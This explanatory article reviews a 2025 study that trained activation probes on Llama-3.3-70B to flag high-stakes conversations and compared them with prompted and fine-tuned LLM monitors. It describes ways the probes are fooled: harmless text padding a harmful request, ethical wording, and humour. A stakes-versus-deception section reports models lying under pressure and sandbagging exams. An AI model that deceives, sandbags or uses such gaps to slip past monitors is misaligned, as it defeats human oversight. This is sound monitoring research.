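# Activation probes for detecting high-stakes conversations with language models (McKenzie et al., 2025)

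## What the study asked and how it made its data

Activation probes are small classifiers that take a language model's internal numbers as input. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight chat model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to recognise conversations in which much is at stake. They then compared the probes with separate language models that did the same job by reading the text.

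The four lead authors, Alex McKenzie, Urja Pawar, Phil Blandfort and William Bankes, did the work at LASR Labs, a full-time London programme in which teams of three or four write an AI safety paper under a supervisor. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov supervised this team, with guidance from Ekdeep Singh Lubana and support from David Krueger. A preprint came out in June 2025, and McKenzie gave a talk on it on 19 July at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The final version appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, another large one.

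McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues wanted a cheaper way to flag worrying conversations with a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot can have a second language model read the conversations. In a summary of the study for the forum LessWrong, they wrote that this often works but is expensive if the second model has to read everything. Simple rule-based filters are cheap but not accurate enough. A probe might be both cheap and accurate enough, because it classifies internal numbers that the chatbot has already computed while answering, which takes very little extra arithmetic.

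### Terms and measures

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers. For each token, it keeps a vector of 8,192 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The vector's values at a given layer are called activations. McKenzie and colleagues' probes used activations from layer 31 only, and applied one of several pooling rules to combine the tokens' values into one score per conversation.

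Here, Llama-3.3-70B is the monitored model, the one that talks to the user. An LLM monitor is a separate language model that reads the conversation as text and classifies it. It is either given written instructions for this task (prompting) or trained further on labelled examples (fine-tuning).

The study uses two measures of success throughout. One is AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen high-stakes example a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect monitor reaches 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold above which an example counts as high-stakes.

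An operator who has to act on alarms needs a threshold score above which the monitor raises one. The second measure, TPR at 1% FPR (true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate), is the share of high-stakes conversations that the monitor catches when the threshold is set so that 1% of low-stakes conversations raise a false alarm. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still do badly on this measure, because a few low-stakes examples with very high scores can push the threshold above the scores of most high-stakes conversations.

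### What counts as high stakes

McKenzie and colleagues define a high-stakes interaction as one whose context indicates that a language model's outputs or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. Their examples are medical and investment advice that a general-purpose chatbot gives a user.

A conversation can meet this definition without any bad intent. One of the high-stakes training examples is an angry complaint about negligence on a construction site, which no content filter should block. In a harmful request, by contrast, the user wants help with an act that would hurt someone. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, separates the two by training one probe to detect high-stakes situations and another to detect harm in the assistant's reply.

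McKenzie and colleagues do not cleanly separate high-stakes conversations from harmful requests. Their abstract describes high-stakes interactions more narrowly, as ones where the text indicates possible significant harm, and two of their six evaluation sets contain many attempts to get harmful output from a model. A probe may score well on those sets partly because it detects harmful requests.

### The training data

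The authors could not find an existing set of conversations sorted by stakes, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write one. When they asked directly for high- and low-stakes messages, GPT-4o relied on particular words to convey the stakes, so they split the work into steps.

First, GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. Each prompt specified a topic, a type of person and a factor that should make the stakes differ, such as permanent harm, financial consequences or the need for an emergency response. The prompts drew on 17 factors and more than 40 topics, from military espionage to pets. One prompt combined the environment, teachers and students, and permanent harm. GPT-4o responded with a high-stakes situation in which a class finds dead fish on a beach and traces them to a chemical plant, and a low-stakes one in which pupils have begun to lose interest in a school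 composting project.

Next, GPT-4o turned each pair of situations into a pair of messages, with the instruction to make them "as similar as possible while staying true to their respective situations". The authors varied four features:

- tone: casual, overly polite, angry or vulnerable
- length: roughly 20, 50, 100 or 200 words
- language: English, French, German or Hindi
- style: a question, a prompt to a language model, a response to the situation, a statement in the third person or one from a character's perspective

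For the situations above, both messages are questions in English with a vulnerable tone. In the high-stakes message, someone in a coastal community asks how to gather evidence against the plant "before irreversible damage to our marine ecosystem occurs". In the low-stakes message, an anxious teacher asks how to "reignite student enthusiasm" for composting.

The two messages in a pair share a tone and a format but hardly any wording. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) reused 3,000 of the training examples in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, and note that the pairs match in situation but not in text. In the pair they print, one user asks for help assessing the risk that a dam will fail, with lives at stake, and the other wants ideas for a park that everyone will love. Because both messages come from the same topic, the topic alone cannot show which one is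 high-stakes, though the vocabulary can.

McKenzie and colleagues tried to limit this with two filters. First, GPT-4o rated each message's stakes and its own confidence in that rating, both from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. One message they dropped, about journalists carefully checking the claimed economic benefits of an organic farming scheme, was neither trivial nor grave. They then trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a text and how often each appears, identified the words it relied on most, and removed the samples that those words dominated. These words included "safety", "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes, and "minor", "simple" and "whiskers" for low stakes.

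This left 8,000 examples, but the filter did not solve the problem. The authors report that a bag-of-words classifier labels 88.9% of the training data correctly, where guessing would get about half. A probe trained on this data could therefore do fairly well using vocabulary alone. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a similar problem with probes for malicious prompts, which mostly learned trigger words and habits of phrasing, and did poorly once the researchers controlled for them.

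Two checks by McKenzie and colleagues help show whether the probe relies on telltale words. A classifier built on word statistics and trained on the same examples did far worse than the probe on the evaluation sets, so the probe must use something beyond word counts. But it evidently still picked up some telltale vocabulary. When the researchers wrote tricky messages by hand, the probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted the word "emergency".

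Only 1,377 of the 8,000 examples are prompts to a language model and another 1,518 are questions, so close to two thirds are statements of some kind. One low-stakes example is a remark that heritage recipes might enrich a documentary. People rarely type such things into a chatbot. However, McKenzie et al. found that a probe trained on one tone, language, length or style kept its accuracy on the others, which suggests that the unusual mix of styles does little harm.

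The exact number of examples doesn't seem critical either. Checkervarty trained high-stakes probes on another model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, using synthetic data from four models, none of them GPT-4o. When the instructions for generating the data described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets, the probes didn't improve noticeably beyond 110 to 170 examples, regardless of which model wrote them.

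### The six evaluation sets

To test whether the probes work on text that GPT-4o didn't write, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o label six existing datasets for stakes. The last column of the table gives each dataset's KL divergence, which measures how much its word frequencies differ from those of the training data. Identical frequencies would give 0, and a held-out part of the synthetic data gives 0.02.

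| Evaluation set | Contents | Test examples | Mean length in tokens | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | conversations between people and a chat model, many with harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 | 1.77 |
| Aya Redteaming | short prompts meant to provoke harmful output | 1,513 | 23 | 0.82 |
| ToolACE | synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 | 804 | 2.11 |
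| MT Samples | medical reports by doctors | 604 | 785 | 1.76 |
| Mental Health | social media posts, many about mental illness | 540 | 170 | 1.81 |
| MTS Dialog | conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 | 2.50 |

The training messages average 99 tokens and consist of a single turn, while three of the six evaluation sets contain exchanges over several turns. By these measures, the evaluation data are far out-of-distribution (drawn from a different source than the training data). In their LessWrong summary, the authors call all six sets "real-world", which is accurate for five of them, but ToolACE is synthetic, and the authors label it so in the paper.

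Four of the sets also have a development portion, which McKenzie et al. used while developing their methods. They kept Mental Health and Aya Redteaming aside until the end, so these two are the strictest test of how well the probes work on unfamiliar material.

McKenzie et al. balanced each set so that half of its examples are high-stakes. (Aya has 1,513 examples, an odd number, so its split cannot be exact.) Balancing does not bias AUROC or TPR at 1% FPR, because both are computed from rates within each class. But it hides how many alarms would be false in use. For example, a monitor that catches half of all high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate would raise 2,500 correct alarms and 50 false ones on 10,000 balanced examples. If only one in a hundred of those 10,000 were high-stakes, the same monitor would raise 50 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about two-thirds of its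 alarms would be false.

Dropping the ambiguous cases has a larger effect on the scores. As with the training data, the authors removed every example with a stakes score from 4 to 7 and every example that GPT-4o rated with low confidence. They give the confidence cut-off for the evaluation sets as 8 in two places and as 6 in a third. The remaining examples are rated either 1 to 3 or 8 to 10. These two groups are the easiest to tell apart, so any monitor, whether a probe or a language model, should score better here than it would on unfiltered traffic. A deployed probe would also have to score the conversations in between, which the reported false alarm rates don't cover.

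### Whether the labels measure stakes

GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training messages, and it also labelled the evaluation sets. It was told to judge whether the situation was high-stakes, but its instructions did not define "high-stakes": "Use your prior knowledge to make the best judgement." A probe that does well may therefore have learned only GPT-4o's idea of stakes, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge.

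The main defence of GPT-4o's labels is a comparison with human judgement. The study's main contributors scored 20 examples from each evaluation set by hand, with two people scoring each example. When the scores were converted to high or low stakes, the human verdict matched GPT-4o's in 86.7% of cases, while the two humans matched each other in only 77.6%.

People agreed with GPT-4o more often than with one another, as one would expect if GPT-4o's answers were close to the annotators' common view. Suppose that each example has a consensus answer, that GPT-4o always gives it, and that each person independently departs from it 13.3% of the time. Each person then agrees with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time. Two people agree with each other when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.867² + 0.133², or about 77%, of cases.

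This agreement supports the labels, though less firmly than the percentages suggest. The sample is small, and with margins of error of about 9 points on the first figure and 14 on the second, the gap between them could be chance. The annotators had also designed the study and shared an understanding of its central term, so outsiders might agree less. Their examples came from sets that already excluded the cases GPT-4o had labelled ambiguous, yet two of them still disagreed on more than a fifth of this easier material.

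Human and machine labels matched most often on MT Samples, in 93% of cases, and least often on Aya Redteaming, in 75%. On Aya, the humans agreed with each other only 58% of the time. The authors point out that many of its prompts require knowledge of a particular culture. Any monitor's score on Aya is therefore a poor measure of how well it detects what people consider high stakes.

Checkervarty's later work shows that GPT-4o's labels are at least consistent. He reused four of the evaluation sets with those labels, trained probes directly on part of each set, and tested them on the rest. The probes, which are small classifiers that read another model's activations, predicted the labels almost perfectly, with a mean AUROC of 0.981. This does not show that GPT-4o has the right idea of high stakes, because a consistent judge with a peculiar idea of stakes would produce the same result.

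### Stakes and deception

The authors also defend their labels by arguing that stakes correlate with behaviour a monitor should catch. They were interested in stakes partly because earlier studies found that language models deceive more under pressure, which tends to accompany high stakes. To test the link, they had GPT-4o rate the stakes in several datasets that record whether Llama-3.3-70B behaved deceptively, then averaged the deception scores at each level of stakes.

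Deception rose with the stakes on two kinds of data. One was AI Liar, whose scenarios give the model a goal and then have a user question the model. The other was the sandbagging sets, which test whether a model deliberately does worse on an exam than it can. Deception had no clear relation to the stakes on Roleplaying, where the model plays a character with a reason to lie, or on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether pressure makes a model replace a true answer with a false one.

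In MASK, GPT-4o's stakes ratings rose with the pressure in the prompt but did not track whether Llama-3.3-70B lied. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o rated a prompt as high-stakes when it detected an attempt to force a lie, whether or not Llama then lied.

On the AI Audit dataset, by contrast, the model deceived less often as the stakes rose. Deception there means failing to tell an auditor about a possible breach of the rules. McKenzie et al. guess that Llama-3.3-70B is more likely to report a breach when it is serious. They call the overall picture unclear and recommend pairing a stakes probe with a separate deception probe, since a conversation that triggers both probes needs a different response from one that is only high-stakes.

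## How the probes turn a conversation into one score

The probe scores each token in a conversation that Llama-3.3-70B is about to answer. It multiplies each of the token's 8,192 activations at layer 31 by a learned weight and adds up the products (a dot product). A pooling rule then combines the token scores, and a sigmoid function turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

The score of token t is sₜ = θ·aₜ, where aₜ is the token's activation vector and θ is the probe's vector of learned weights. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts the pooled score to a probability. A pooled score of 0 gives 0.5, a large positive score gives nearly 1, and a large negative score gives nearly 0.

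A probe consists only of its learned weights. Five of the six designs that McKenzie and colleagues compared have 8,192 weights, and the sixth has twice as many. Training a probe leaves Llama's own weights unchanged.

### Choosing the layer and training the weights

McKenzie et al. chose layer 31 by five-fold cross-validation on the synthetic data. They split the data into five parts, trained an early version of the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been the test set once. When they later plotted a mean-pooling probe's accuracy by layer, it peaked at layer 30 and declined slowly after that, so keeping layer 31 is unlikely to have made much difference. The search used only synthetic conversations, so it does not show which layer works best on real ones.

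The residual stream may not be the best place to read from either. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. They compared the residual stream with the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, which write to it. On the chemical data, probes on MLP outputs beat probes on the residual stream by 6.6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model, as measured by a variant of AUROC that concentrates on low false positive rates. They published no such comparison for stakes, but they chose attention outputs for their own high-stakes probes.

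The probe is trained on 8,000 conversations, each with a single label for the whole conversation. The labels don't mark which words make a message high-stakes, so the probe has to learn that from the conversation labels. The pooling rule affects what the probe learns as well as how it calculates the final score. If the rule takes the maximum, only the highest-scoring token in each message influences the next weight update, whereas if it takes the mean, every token has an equal influence.

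McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes with AdamW, a standard optimisation algorithm, for up to 200 passes through the data, and stopped early when a probe no longer improved. Training took at most two hours on one A100 graphics processor, with the activations already stored.

### Six pooling rules

The table gives the score of a conversation with n tokens, before the sigmoid.

| Rule | Pooled score | Effect |
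|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | every token counts equally |
| Max | the largest sₜ | one token decides |
| Last token | sₙ | the final token decides |
| Max of rolling means | the largest value of (sᵢ + … + sᵢ₊₃₉) / 40 | the highest-scoring stretch of 40 tokens decides |
| Softmax | Σ wₜsₜ, where wₜ = exp(sₜ/5) / Σ exp(sᵤ/5) | every token counts, high-scoring ones more |
| Attention | Σ wₜsₜ, where wₜ = exp(qₜ) / Σ exp(qᵤ) and qₜ = η·aₜ | every token counts, by a separately learned weight |

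The softmax and attention rules both take a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1, but they set the weights differently. Softmax bases each token's weight on that token's own score. The 5 in the formula is the temperature. The result always lies between the mean and the max, and it approaches the mean at very high temperatures and the max at temperatures close to zero.

Attention pooling uses a second vector of learned weights, η, to give each token an attention score qₜ. This score determines how much the token counts, while the ordinary score sₜ, which McKenzie et al. call the concept score, measures how high-stakes the token looks. A token that looks harmless can therefore dominate the result and pull the score below the mean.

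As far as McKenzie et al. knew, nobody had used softmax or max of rolling means in activation probes before. They credit attention pooling to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which built it to help test whether probes on sparse autoencoder features beat probes on raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, most of them zero. The sparse autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of datasets when they pooled over all tokens and the ordinary probes used only the last token. That fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use attention pooling too, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from the pooling.

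An invented example shows how much the score can depend on the pooling rule. Suppose a text has two tokens, "jammer" and then "research". "Jammer" has a concept score of 4 and an attention score of 0, while "research" has a concept score of −2 and an attention score of 2. Attention pooling gives "jammer" a weight of e⁰/(e⁰ + e²), or about 0.12, and "research" the remaining 0.88. The pooled score is 0.12 × 4 + 0.88 × (−2), or about −1.28.

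| Rule | Pooled score | Probability of high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 4 | 0.98 |
| Softmax | 2.61 | 0.93 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.73 |
| Attention | −1.28 | 0.22 |
| Last token | −2 | 0.12 |

The example leaves out max of rolling means because two tokens don't fill a window of 40. The average prompt in Aya Redteaming, at 23 tokens, doesn't fill it either, and the published formula does not cover that case. The example also simplifies by giving every rule the same concept scores. In practice each probe learns its own weights, so the token scores would differ too.

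The numbers are made up, but the pattern comes from a real prompt whose token scores McKenzie and colleagues published. In that prompt, "jammer" has a high concept score, but "research" and "purposes" have the highest attention scores, and the probe classifies the prompt as low-stakes. In another of their prompts, about money laundering, the words with the highest concept scores also have high attention scores, and the probe classifies the prompt as high-stakes.

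### Which rule worked best

Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best across the six evaluation sets, with similar scores. Last-token pooling was consistently poor. The two rules based on a maximum scored in between, though they nearly matched the top three on MTS Dialog, a set of doctor-patient conversations.

McKenzie et al. think the three leading rules do best because only they take every token into account, and whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. They suggest that MTS Dialog is an exception because specific words may be enough to identify a high-stakes conversation in that set. MTS Dialog has only 86 test examples, so its results are weak evidence.

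The explanation fits the max rules better than it fits last-token pooling. A language model's layers pass information forward from earlier tokens, so the last token's activations can in principle reflect the whole conversation. The poor result for last-token pooling suggests that at layer 31 these activations either don't contain enough of the relevant information or don't contain it in a form that a dot product can detect.

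McKenzie and colleagues used attention pooling for most of their remaining experiments because it had the highest mean AUROC on the development data, above 0.95. Softmax scored slightly higher on the test sets. They were right not to switch, since choosing a rule by its test results would have inflated those results. But because the order reversed, the ranking of these two rules is weak evidence that either is better.

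Mean pooling did best when there were few training examples, and attention and softmax pooling overtook it only when there were enough. This makes sense for attention pooling, which has twice as many weights to learn as mean pooling.

### Where the attention probe goes wrong

The authors wrote roughly 100 tricky prompts by hand to find the attention probe's weak points. They describe the kinds of failure they found but give no error rates, so the paper doesn't show how often these failures occur.

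Some harmless messages scored too high because of a single word, such as "emergency" in the message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors. A weighted average should dilute one odd word unless that word has both a high concept score and a high attention score. The synthetic training data probably contributed to these errors, since "emergency" was one of its telltale words. Max pooling would be even more prone to them, because one high-scoring word is always enough to raise the whole conversation's score.

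Other messages scored too low because something harmless surrounded the serious part. In one, a harmful request came after a request for a travel itinerary. Averaging causes this. If a serious request has 10 tokens that each score 4, mean pooling gives it a score of 4 and a probability of 0.98. Adding 30 tokens that each score −2 before it lowers the score to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38. Attention pooling can avoid this if it gives the serious tokens most of the weight. But each training message came from a single situation, so the probe had little chance to learn how to score a text that combines two. A max rule would still pick out the serious part, although no fixed rule in the table solves both problems.

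Prompts that used ethical language to describe something unethical, such as "responsible money laundering", could also mislead the probe. In the jammer prompt, the probe puts most of the weight on the reassuring words, which shows how this can happen.

Humour also sometimes lowered the score of serious content, and pooling explains at most part of this effect. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that Llama misinterprets the user's intent. If so, the activations already represent the message as a joke, and every pooling rule starts from token scores that are too low. A joke at the end of a message, however, could lower the average but not the scores of the words before it, because in a model like Llama a token's activations depend only on the text up to that token.

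The probes also made errors on the evaluation sets. On Mental Health, they often raised false alarms on very short posts such as "What's the schedule?", which contain little context to pool. On ToolACE, they missed cases where the stakes depended on where the model was deployed. Quoting a share price is routine in most settings, but the stakes are high when a trading firm acts on the number. If the text doesn't mention the firm's situation, a probe can't detect those stakes, however it combines the tokens.

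### Later changes to the scoring

He and colleagues tried to prevent single words from causing false alarms on innocent scientific text, where the vocabulary of biology or chemistry is enough to set off a probe. They average the token scores over sliding windows of 16 tokens and use the mean of the eight highest averages as the score in training. One alarming word can't raise this score much unless its neighbours also score high. They also add a penalty when the window scores of a harmless example vary a lot, which discourages isolated spikes. The penalty doesn't apply to harmful examples, because real evidence of harm may be scattered through a conversation.

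This method produces a running score while the model is still writing its answer, unlike the mean, softmax and attention rules. On the biological data, at a 1% false positive rate, it caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than an earlier running-score method.

They also trained and tested it on the high-stakes data, with attention pooling and the study's mean and softmax probes as baselines. They count 9,908 training examples and score the results by log-space AUROC, which plots false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. Averaging their published scores over the six evaluation sets gives these percentages:

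| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 69.7 | 69.6 | 72.3 |
| Softmax | 67.7 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| Mean | 67.1 | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| Segment-level | 66.5 | 67.2 | 67.9 |

All three older rules beat He and colleagues' new one on all three models, and attention pooling leads it by 2.4 to 4.4 points. Their text gives a smaller gap, saying that their method trails the best baseline by at most 1.4%. Their method has the highest ordinary AUROC, but by less than 0.3 points. They attribute the weaker result to short conversations, about 300 tokens compared with 3,000 in the weapons data, and to a loose definition of high stakes.

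So the three leading rules hold up on other models and other activations, at least for stakes. They do not hold up everywhere. On a private set of biological conversations, with Gemma-2-9B as the monitored model, softmax pooling scored 73.1%, while attention managed 32.1% and the mean 26.1%. Anyone who builds a probe for a different concept would have to compare the pooling rules again. (Google researchers have since proposed other rules, mainly for long inputs.)

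*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) keeps mean pooling, which averages the activation vectors into one vector z, but computes the score as a polynomial in z. The first part of the polynomial is a linear probe, w₀ + w·z, where w₀ is a constant. This is essentially the study's mean probe, because taking the dot product with the average vector gives the same number as averaging the dot products. The higher terms multiply activations together, so a combination of activations can count as evidence even if none of them does alone. To keep the number of weights manageable, the probe restricts the term of degree k to the form Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·z)ᵏ, a sum over 64 learned vectors uᵣ with coefficients λᵣ.

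Training adds one term at a time and freezes the earlier ones, so the probe can stop after any term and still give a usable answer. It stops after the linear part for clear cases and computes the higher terms only for doubtful ones.

The gains were small. Oldfield and colleagues tested for harmful prompts, not high stakes, and measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught. With all five degrees, F1 rose from 88.0 to 88.9 on Gemma-3-27B, from 86.7 to 88.1 on gpt-oss-20b and from 83.2 to 84.5 on Llama-3.2-3B, but barely changed on Qwen3-30B. They had 86,800 training examples, more than ten times as many as the high-stakes dataset, and they expect smaller datasets to need stronger safeguards against overfitting.

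## Accuracy against prompted and fine-tuned language models

McKenzie and colleagues compared the probes with prompted and fine-tuned LLM monitors, and with a much simpler text classifier that served as a lower bound.

### The competing monitors

The prompted monitors were six chat models from Meta's Llama-3 and Google's Gemma-3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The largest was Llama-3.3-70B, the monitored model itself, which reread the conversation with instructions to judge the stakes. Chat models often refused to respond when a conversation contained harmful requests, so McKenzie et al. computed how likely each model was to produce each of two fixed continuations, one for each verdict, instead of having it write an answer. If a model gives "high" a probability of 0.03 and "low" a probability of 0.01, the monitor's score is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75.

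The wording of the instructions could make a large difference, especially for small models. McKenzie et al. wrote four templates, including one that asks for a single word and one that offers options A and B. For each model, they kept the template with the highest mean AUROC on the development data. They chose the templates using an earlier version of the datasets, so some models got a template that wasn't their best.

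McKenzie et al. also fine-tuned four models as monitors, namely the 1B Llama and Gemma models, Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma-3-12B. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a linear classifier and trained the whole model on the synthetic data. Technical limitations kept them from fine-tuning the 27B and 70B models, so the comparison lacks a fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, which might have been the strongest monitor.

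The fine-tuned scores are also less certain than the others because they varied a lot between training runs. Changing only the number of batches processed between weight updates moved Gemma-3-12B's AUROC on the ToolACE development data from below 0.7 to about 0.9. Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than the larger Gemma-3-12B, and McKenzie et al. suspect that poorly chosen settings lowered Gemma's score.

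A word-statistics classifier served as the lower bound and did far worse than the probe. It was a support vector machine that gave more weight to words that were frequent in a text but rare elsewhere. McKenzie et al. tried several such classifiers and kept the best one.

### Average accuracy and strict thresholds

The attention probe had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages, the kind of text it was trained on, and a mean AUROC of 0.916 over the six evaluation sets. This means it scored a low-stakes example above a high-stakes one in less than 1% of pairs on the synthetic messages, and in about 8% on average on the evaluation sets.

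Prompted Llama-3.3-70B beat the probe, reaching 0.929. Prompted Gemma-3-27B and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B also beat it. The probe beat all the 1B monitors, both versions of Gemma-3-12B and prompted Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's claim that probes are comparable to medium-sized language models (8 to 12 billion parameters) is fair by this measure.

At a strict threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught about 43% of high-stakes cases, while prompted Llama-3.3-70B caught about 55%. Prompted Llama-3.1-8B also caught more than the probe, despite its lower AUROC. The 8B model must have made more ranking errors overall but given fewer low-stakes conversations a very high score. The probe still beat the 1B models and fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B.

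On Anthropic HH-RLHF, the probes had a higher AUROC than the fine-tuned models, but both caught few high-stakes cases at low false positive rates, where the prompted model did much better. The synthetic training data may be partly responsible, since the probes and the fine-tuned models, unlike the prompted model, were trained on the same GPT-4o messages, which contained telltale words. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the LLM monitors could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

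### Two sets of scores for the same models

In an appendix, McKenzie et al. test chain-of-thought prompting, in which the models reason in writing before giving a verdict. The appendix also lists scores for the ordinary prompted monitors, but these are higher than the scores reported for them elsewhere in the paper, although both are supposed to be mean AUROCs over the same six test sets. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

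| Prompted model | Main comparison | Chain-of-thought appendix, no reasoning | Chain-of-thought appendix, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.929 | 0.970 | 0.928 |
| Gemma-3-27B | — | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| Gemma-3-12B | — | 0.908 | 0.959 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.877 | 0.916 | 0.901 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | — | 0.766 | 0.544 |
| Gemma-3-1B | — | 0.713 | 0.597 |

The paper does not explain the gap between the two sets of figures, which matters for the main result. The probe ranks 8.4% of pairs incorrectly. If 0.929 is right, Llama-3.3-70B makes nearly as many errors, at 7.1%. If 0.970 is right, it makes errors on only 3% of pairs, and the probe makes almost three times as many. With the higher figures, the probe would also tie with prompted Llama-3.1-8B at 0.916 instead of beating it.

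Written reasoning helped Gemma-3-12B a great deal, making it a much stronger competitor to the probes than the medium-sized monitors in the main comparison. It hurt Llama-3.3-70B, and the 1B models often failed to give a valid answer (77% of the time for Llama-3.2-1B). McKenzie et al. consider the method too slow for real-time monitoring because the model has to write out its reasoning token by token.

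McKenzie et al. also tested two outside models, DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.0, which scored 0.958 and 0.960. They think these models may understand "high-stakes" differently from GPT-4o, which supplied the answers counted as correct. A monitor loses points whenever it disagrees with GPT-4o, even if its own judgement is better, so small differences near the top of the table are weak evidence of which model judges stakes best.

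### Differences between datasets

On the four datasets with a development portion, the probes scored about as well as the LLM monitors. The two datasets held out until the end gave opposite results.

On Aya Redteaming, the probes did much better than every LLM monitor except prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The probes' AUROC of 0.90 was slightly below their average, so the set was hard for all the methods. McKenzie et al. suggest that judgements about these prompts are fuzzy and may differ between language models, since both successful methods relied on Llama-3.3-70B. For that to explain the result, Llama-3.3-70B's judgements of stakes would have to be closer to GPT-4o's than the other models' are. Alternatively, the largest model may handle Aya's mix of languages and cultural references better.

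On Mental Health, the probes did worse than every LLM monitor, except that the softmax probe beat fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. McKenzie et al. say they don't know why, but they describe some typical errors. The probe raised false alarms on very short posts and on long posts about depression that also discussed ways of coping. In one of the long posts, the writer mentions wanting to kill themselves, then shares a method of venting and thanks the readers.

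That counts as a false alarm only if GPT-4o labelled the post low-stakes, and many operators would rather have the alarm. But questionable labels can't explain much of the poor result, because the human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of the examples they checked from this set, and the other monitors did better on the same labels.

On ToolACE, the probes missed conversations whose stakes depended on the deployment setting. GPT-4o labelled them from the text alone, so it presumably inferred the setting from clues that the probes missed.

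At a 1% false positive rate, the probes did poorly on every dataset except MT Samples, which consists of medical reports. Their scores also usually understate the probability that GPT-4o would call a conversation high-stakes, by amounts that vary across datasets. This doesn't affect AUROC, but an operator who set the threshold at 0.5 would miss more high-stakes conversations than expected.

### Adding examples from the deployment setting

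A company that runs a chatbot can label some of its own conversations and train the probe on them. McKenzie and colleagues simulated this with the development portions of four evaluation sets. They took a probe trained on the synthetic data and trained it for 20 more passes on a small number of these samples, half of them high-stakes.

According to McKenzie and colleagues' LessWrong summary, training probes on 32 deployment samples as well as the synthetic data raised their mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 samples, it rose above 0.97, higher than that of any LLM monitor. Probes trained only on deployment samples did worse, especially when there were few samples, and a small gap remained even at 256.

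The comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on deployment samples and the LLM monitors were not, as McKenzie et al. acknowledge. The development data helped to choose the monitors' instructions, but their prompts included no worked examples. On synthetic data, the probes needed fewer examples than fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to do well, so they might keep an advantage when labels are scarce, but nobody has tested this with deployment samples. The probe's lead would also be very small if the true score of prompted Llama-3.3-70B is closer to 0.970 than to 0.929.

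Extra labels do seem to help, since Checkervarty's near-perfect probes were trained on examples from the evaluation sets. He also found that examples from one setting help in others. A probe trained on real conversations from one of the four sets typically scored 0.87 on the rest. Probes that check whether a reply follows the user's instructions scored only 0.59 in the equivalent test.

Real traffic may contain very few high-stakes conversations to label, whereas the study's samples were evenly split. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether many negative examples can make up for a shortage of positive ones. With 1 to 10 positives, adding hundreds or thousands of negatives raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average, compared with balanced training. With 50 or more positives, the benefit almost disappeared. Their probes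 detected spam and dishonesty, so the result may not apply to stakes, but it suggests that operators shouldn't discard low-stakes examples just to balance the data.

Deployment samples may also explain why these results differ from those of researchers at OpenAI. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that probes can substantially outperform prompting when there is enough training data. McKenzie and colleagues' probe performed worse than the best prompted model until it had deployment samples. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference to Tillman and Mossing's use of real training data that was closer to their test data, and to the fact that McKenzie and colleagues' prompted monitors were "extensively optimized".

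The first reason fits the evidence well, since the high-stakes probe also overtook prompting once it had real examples from the target setting. The second is weaker, because the optimisation consisted of choosing among four templates, and the authors admit that some models didn't get the best one.

### Smaller models and a weaker replication

McKenzie et al. also trained attention probes on two smaller models. The mean AUROC was 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B, compared with 0.916 for Llama-3.3-70B. Checkervarty likewise got lower scores on smaller models.

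The 8B probe scored slightly higher than the same model when prompted (0.887 against 0.877), while the 70B probe scored lower than the prompted 70B model. McKenzie and colleagues infer that probes may be particularly valuable for smaller models. That inference depends on the lower set of prompted scores, because the higher figure for the prompted 8B model, 0.916, exceeds the probe's score.

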